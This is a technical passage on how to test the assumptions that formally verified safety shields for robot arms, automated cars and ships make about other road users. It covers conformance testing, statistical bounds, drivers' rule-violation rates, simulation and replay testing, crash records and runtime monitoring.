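| What the proof covers | No contact while the arm is moving | No collision caused by the ego agent | Compliance with the formal rules |

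The arm in the first column follows the 2022 shield and has the simplest proof. It can stop before a person has moved half a metre, and then stay still. The shield does not assume that people follow any rules, so the proof fails only if a person moves faster than the assumed limit or the sensors fail to detect them.

Standing still is not generally a safe state for a car, so its safety proof ends with the car at a safe distance from the vehicle ahead. The proof holds only if the driver behind also keeps a safe distance.

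Ships have the most time to calculate. The simulated ship moves in steps of ten seconds, while the road shields had to decide every 0.4 seconds. But maritime law doesn't define a safe outcome when another ship fails to give way, or set an order of priority when three ships meet. Faster computers can't fill these gaps, and Krasowski and Althoff conclude that the collision regulations (COLREGS) must be extended before compliance among several ships can be proved.

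## How can the assumptions about others be tested?

Designers choose the limits that a shield assumes for the motion of others, such as a maximum speed of 2 m/s for a worker's hand, or a maximum acceleration of 0.045 m/s² for a ship and 8 or 11.5 m/s² for a car. They also choose which traffic rules to assume others will follow. A proof takes these assumptions as given, so only observation can show whether they hold for real people.

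### Comparing recordings with predictions

The basic method is conformance testing. The tester takes a recording of a road user, starts the prediction from one moment in it, and checks whether the later recorded positions lie inside the predicted occupancy. The tester then repeats this from each later moment in the recording.

A model is reachset conformant if, at every time step and in every situation, its reachable set contains everything the real system can do. *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024) calls this property necessary and sufficient for transferring a safety result from the model to the real system. If a designer later replaces the program that computes the sets with one that gives tighter sets, the old conformance test no longer counts, because a recorded position that was inside the old set may lie outside the new one.

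Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff (2026), in *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees*, contrast this reachable-set test with trace conformance, which requires the model to reproduce each movement as a whole. Suppose a model lets a car stay in either the left or the right lane for two steps, and a real driver starts left and moves right. The model passes the reachable-set test because both positions are in the reachable sets, but it fails trace conformance because it cannot reproduce the lane change. The reachable-set test is enough for collision avoidance, which depends only on where the car could be at each time. A rule about the order of events, such as a ship's duty to turn and then leave the collision course, needs trace conformance.

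In *Set-Based Prediction of Pedestrians in Urban Environments Considering Formalized Traffic Rules*, Koschi, Pek and colleagues tested a model in which pedestrians walk at up to 2 m/s and accelerate at up to 0.6 m/s². They predicted two seconds ahead for 11 pedestrians recorded from a moving car, and for 389 in a street scene in Zurich. Every recorded position lay inside the predicted region.

The first of these tests was easy to pass. The car's sensors could be wrong by up to 0.96 m in position and 1.5 m/s in speed. These errors alone can extend the region by almost 4 m after two seconds, while the acceleration limit adds only 1.2 m. The Zurich recordings were more precise, but Koschi and colleagues had based the acceleration limit on the same video source, so that test was partly circular.

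### A pedestrian who speeds up

A hypothetical case shows what a failed test looks like. A pedestrian walks at 0.8 m/s, and the sensors may be wrong by 0.15 m and 0.15 m/s. With an acceleration limit of 0.6 m/s², the predicted region extends forward after t seconds by

0.15 + 0.95t + 0.3t² metres.

The pedestrian now hurries for a bus and accelerates at 1.2 m/s², twice the limit, covering 0.8t + 0.6t² metres in t seconds. The test detects nothing during the first second because the extra distance is within the allowance for sensor error. At one second, the pedestrian has covered 1.4 m, the furthest the region allows. If the pedestrian then continues at a steady 2 m/s, the total distance at 1.5 seconds is 2.4 m, 0.15 m outside the region.

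One such recording is enough to refute the limit if the sensor errors were no larger than stated. Raising the limit to 1.2 m/s² would cover this pedestrian, but for every pedestrian the car meets, it would double the distance that acceleration adds to the region after two seconds, from 1.2 to 2.4 m.

When a measurement exceeds the assumed limit, it is often unclear whether the person actually moved that way or the sensor was wrong. The corrections on the Munich test drives had this problem, even though the acceleration limit for pedestrians was looser there, at 1 m/s².

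### Why a clean test is not a proof

If a share p of all pedestrians would leave the predicted region, the probability that n independently chosen pedestrians all stay inside is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 389 pedestrians, this falls below 5% only when p exceeds about 0.8%. The Zurich result is therefore compatible with one pedestrian in 130 leaving the region, and a car in a city centre could meet several such pedestrians a day. For the 11 pedestrians in the other recording, the same 5% threshold allows p to be as high as 24%. Predicting the same 11 people thousands of times does not help much, because the predictions are not independent.

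Choosing the limits from data raises the same problem. *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data* (Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal, 2023) follows IEEE 2846, an industry standard under which designers assume "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour. The paper sets the limit at the most extreme value observed in nearly three hours of drone recordings from a university campus in Aachen. In 328 cases of a car following another vehicle, the hardest braking was about 2 m/s².

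The ranking argument behind conformal prediction gives the next case a 1/329 (0.3%) probability of exceeding the previous maximum, if it is like the others. The ranking does not show how far the next driver will exceed that maximum, which affects the gap the ego agent needs. Suppose both cars travel at 13.9 m/s, the local speed limit, and the ego agent reacts within 0.3 seconds and brakes at 8 m/s². It needs a gap of only 12 cm if the leader never brakes harder than 2 m/s², but 4.2 m if the leader also brakes at 8 m/s².

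Some of the other limits are even less plausible. In 73 cases of a cyclist beside a car, the highest sideways speed was 0.0 m/s, and using this as a limit would mean assuming cyclists never drift towards cars. Certad and colleagues warn that their limit for pedestrians walking ahead of a car may not be representative, since it is based on only three.

Lützow and colleagues make the fitting of limits more systematic. Their program looks for the smallest uncertainty sets that contain every recorded movement, and they prove how well the result will cover new ones. With n recordings and d adjustable limits, the average probability that a new case conforms is at least

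1 − d/(n + 1).

A stronger bound applies to the particular model obtained. For a pendulum with five adjustable limits, 500 recordings are enough to conclude that a new case conforms with probability at least 95%, with less than a one in a million chance that this conclusion is wrong. Raising 95% to 98% at the same confidence takes about 1,160 recordings, and no number of recordings gives certainty.

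These bounds require the recordings to be independent and to come from the same distribution as the cases that arise in use. Lützow and colleagues tested the method on a simulated pendulum and quadrotor and on data from an industrial robot. Both requirements are much harder to meet with recordings of people. Recordings from a campus on weekdays don't represent a city at night, and nobody in them was responding to a car driven by the new policy.

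### How often drivers break the rules

Counting violations is a more useful way to test a worst-case assumption than comparing it with averages. *Traffic and Safety Rule Compliance of Humans in Diverse Driving Situations* (2024) compares four large driving datasets and reports average accelerations of 0.11 to 0.2 m/s² and average gaps of 18 to 30 m. These figures describe ordinary driving, so although the accelerations are far below an assumed braking limit of 8 m/s², they don't show whether the limit holds in emergencies.

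Bogdoll, Nekolla and colleagues did this for 103,354 recordings of 20 seconds each from six American cities (*Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior*, 2022). Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll wrote German motorway rules in temporal logic and checked them on recordings of merging traffic in Germany and China (*Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, 2020).

| Rule | How often drivers broke it | Source |
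|---|---|---|
| Stay three seconds behind the car ahead | Just under half of drivers, at least slightly | Bogdoll and colleagues |
| Obey the speed limit | Up to 40% of the time, leaving out slow traffic | Bogdoll and colleagues |
| Keep a safe distance from the car ahead | About 8% of the time in Germany, 4% in China | Esterle and colleagues |
| Leave a safe distance to the car behind when changing lanes | About one lane change in four | Esterle and colleagues |
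| Take turns where a lane ends | About 1% of vehicles in Germany, over 2% in China | Esterle and colleagues |

Most drivers in the first row broke the three-second recommendation but still satisfied the assumption that a shield makes. At equal speeds, a driver who reacts within a second and brakes as hard as the car ahead needs a gap of only one second. Almost 80% of the drivers averaged at least 2.25 seconds, three quarters of the recommended gap, and hardly any averaged less than 1.2 seconds. But Bogdoll and colleagues averaged over each driver's whole recording, so a brief dangerous gap would barely change the result.

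Speeding was frequent but mostly mild, and few drivers exceeded the limit by more than a third. SPOT allows for speeds up to 20% above the limit, so some drivers may have been outside the area it predicted until the program detected that they were going faster.

The lane-change figure is the most serious, because SPOT assumes that drivers leave the ego agent a safe distance when they change lanes. Esterle and colleagues calculated that distance with the same reaction time as SPOT's current default. If one lane change in four leaves too little room, SPOT's prediction excludes something that drivers do routinely. Esterle and colleagues' recordings come from crowded merging areas, where gaps are short, so the rate on an open motorway may well be lower. The rate also depends on the formula. An earlier check of the safe-distance rule that left out reaction time found far fewer violations.

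Right-of-way violations are harder to count because the law can be unclear. German regulations give priority to traffic on the main carriageway but also require drivers to let others in one by one where a lane ends. Esterle and colleagues point out that the regulations do not specify which rule prevails, and that courts often divide the blame after a collision. A shield therefore has no firm legal basis for assuming that the other driver will yield there. Esterle and colleagues left the general right-of-way rule to later work.

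There is less evidence for cyclists and pedestrians. Koschi and colleagues write that pedestrians often disregard traffic rules, and their prediction allows for this, but they did not measure how often it happens. The corrections for cyclists on the Munich drives cannot be used to count violations, because they include both real violations and cases where the map lacked a cycle lane.

### Traffic that cannot react

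Most of the driving shields described so far were tested only in replayed traffic. The other vehicles' movements are real, including the illegal ones, but those vehicles were reacting to the driver whom the ego agent replaced.

Suppose the original driver travelled at 30 m/s with another car 25 m behind. The ego agent takes the driver's place and slows to 27 m/s. The recorded car behind keeps its speed, closes the gap by 3 m every second and hits the ego agent about eight seconds later. A real driver would have slowed down, so leaving this collision out of the count is reasonable, as Krasowski and colleagues did in their motorway and city tests.

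In another run, the ego agent changes lanes at 25 m/s, 4 m in front of a car travelling at 30 m/s. That car hits it from behind after 0.8 seconds, before a driver with a reaction time of one second could have braked. The ego agent caused this collision, but a tester who excludes every collision from behind would exclude it too. To separate the two cases, the tester can recalculate each collision with a following driver who brakes after a normal reaction time, and exclude only those that this driver would have avoided or that began with an illegally short gap.

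Replay also hides whatever the ego agent provokes, such as a driver who goes first because the ego agent hesitates at a junction.

### Simulated drivers and deliberate opponents

Simulated drivers can respond to traffic, usually by a fixed rule that sets their acceleration from the distance to the vehicle ahead and the difference in speed. This removes the artificial rear-end collisions and shows whether the ego agent can merge when others make room. But drivers who always keep their distance never break the assumptions under test. If the rule caps their braking at 4 m/s², a shield that assumes a maximum of 5 m/s² will pass every run, even if real drivers brake harder.

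The choice of test setting can reverse a result. Wang's barrier-function shield helped the agent reach its goal on motorway recordings but hindered it in SUMO. The unshielded agent also collided less often in SUMO than on the recordings, perhaps partly because simulated drivers brake in time to avoid a careless agent, though the traffic also differed in other ways. SanDRA's tests used reacting cars too, so they provide little evidence about drivers who break rules.

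An adversarial test searches for the opponent movements most likely to cause a collision. Zhao and colleagues describe this as falsification, a way of finding rare dangerous cases that random sampling would miss. If the opponent stays within the shield's assumptions, a collision that is the ego agent's fault reveals an error in the proof or the program. If the opponent is allowed to break those assumptions, a collision shows which violation is most dangerous, but not how often it happens in practice.

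Traffic models learned from recordings can respond in more varied ways than a fixed rule. But they have few examples of rare behaviour to learn from, so they probably won't simulate a swerve that the recordings don't contain.

| Other road users in the test | What the test shows well | Errors it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Replayed recordings | Performance among real movements, legal and illegal | Reactions the ego agent provokes, and its share in collisions from behind |
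| Drivers with a fixed rule | Merging and traffic flow | Limits that are too narrow, and reliance on others' courtesy |
| Opponent within the assumed limits | Mistakes in the proof or the program | Limits that are too narrow |
| Opponent beyond the limits | The damage from each broken assumption | How rare the dangerous movement is |
| Learned drivers | Common reactions in many variations | Behaviour that is rare or absent in the recordings |

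A designer needs at least two kinds of test. The first runs the shield against an opponent that stays within the limits the model assumes, to check that the shield works when those assumptions hold. The second compares the model with recordings of people, to check whether they actually move within those limits.

### What crash records can settle

Tests on public roads include the reactions of real drivers, so nobody has to model them, but crashes are rare. Zhao and colleagues cite a RAND Corporation estimate that establishing acceptable safety for all scenarios would take tens of billions of miles of road tests. They add that a large mileage can mislead, since another million miles on an empty, familiar motorway adds little evidence of safety.

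Suppose a fleet of driverless cars covers 10 million miles and has 20 crashes, 18 of them blamed on someone else. Those 18 crashes are consistent with legal safety but do not prove it. They show that other people broke the rules often enough to cause 18 crashes, but not whether the driverless cars could have avoided the impacts, which matters under the fifth rule of RSS. The other two crashes refute the guarantee only if everyone else obeyed the assumed rules and the sensors worked within their stated error.

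Blame in police and insurance records can be shared, and it depends on how people apply the law rather than on a shield's formulas. If a fleet causes no crashes in 10 million miles, its true rate could still be as high as one every 3.3 million miles, at 95% confidence. A fleet's record is relevant to a shield's proof only if the cars were running that shield.

A designer would learn more from near misses than from crash records alone. If someone cuts in illegally and then drives on at a steady speed, an assumption has failed but no crash is recorded. A log of every moment when another road user left the predicted region would include this failure.

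### Noticing a broken assumption in time

The same comparison can run while the car is driving. Esterle and colleagues translate each traffic rule into an automaton, which takes the vehicles' positions and speeds as input at every time step and changes state when a vehicle breaks the rule. They used the automata on recordings, but the input is the same on the road. For some rules, the alarm comes late by design. Their lane-change rule, for example, applies only once a car crosses the lane boundary, so the monitor reports an unsafe cut-in when the car is already entering the lane.

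Once a road user breaks a rule, Koschi and Althoff's program widens the prediction for that road user alone. Whether this helps depends on how much time is left. In an example from Koschi and colleagues, a pedestrian steps onto the road at 1.40 m/s, and their program at first assumes that the pedestrian will stop as quickly as possible. Half a second later, the pedestrian has taken another step and is moving at 1.58 m/s, and the program predicts a full crossing. A car travelling at 13.8 m/s covers 6.9 m in that half-second.

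Suppose a car is travelling at 13.8 m/s and a pedestrian will cross 25 m ahead. Braking at 8 m/s² takes 11.9 m, so the car must start braking within 13.1 m, or 0.95 seconds, to stop before the crossing point. If the shield needs 0.47 seconds to produce a new plan, as Wang and Althoff's did on average, 0.48 seconds remain for detection.

The monitor would take slightly longer than that to detect a violation by the pedestrian hurrying for the bus. Each of two speed measurements can be off by 0.15 m/s, so the monitor can be sure of a violation only when the measured speed has risen by 0.3 m/s more than the limit allows, which takes 0.5 seconds. The car can save the computing time by starting its stored fail-safe braking as soon as the monitor raises the alarm. However, the shield verified that manoeuvre against the old, narrower prediction, so the safety proof does not cover braking in this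 case.

A more sensitive monitor would raise the alarm sooner but would also react to noise. Koschi and colleagues set the new acceleration limit to the measured value plus its possible error and a small margin. This is cautious, but a single bad measurement can enlarge the region around someone who is walking normally. A car that braked for every such alarm would be unpleasant to ride in and hard to drive behind.

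A graded check can show that the safety margin is shrinking before any assumption has clearly failed. *Online monitoring for safe pedestrian-vehicle interactions* (2019) computes predictions from a series of nested starting sets, each allowing for larger measurement errors than the last. A plan that is safe for the largest set is safe for all the others. If a plan is safe only for the smaller sets, the margin has shrunk, and the car can ease off instead of making an emergency stop.

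Slowing down early can make a large difference. In a simulated scenario by Koschi and colleagues, a pedestrian has just entered a crossing against a red light. The car can stop in time at 12.5 m/s, but at 13.8 m/s it can avoid a collision only by swerving into the next lane, which may be occupied.
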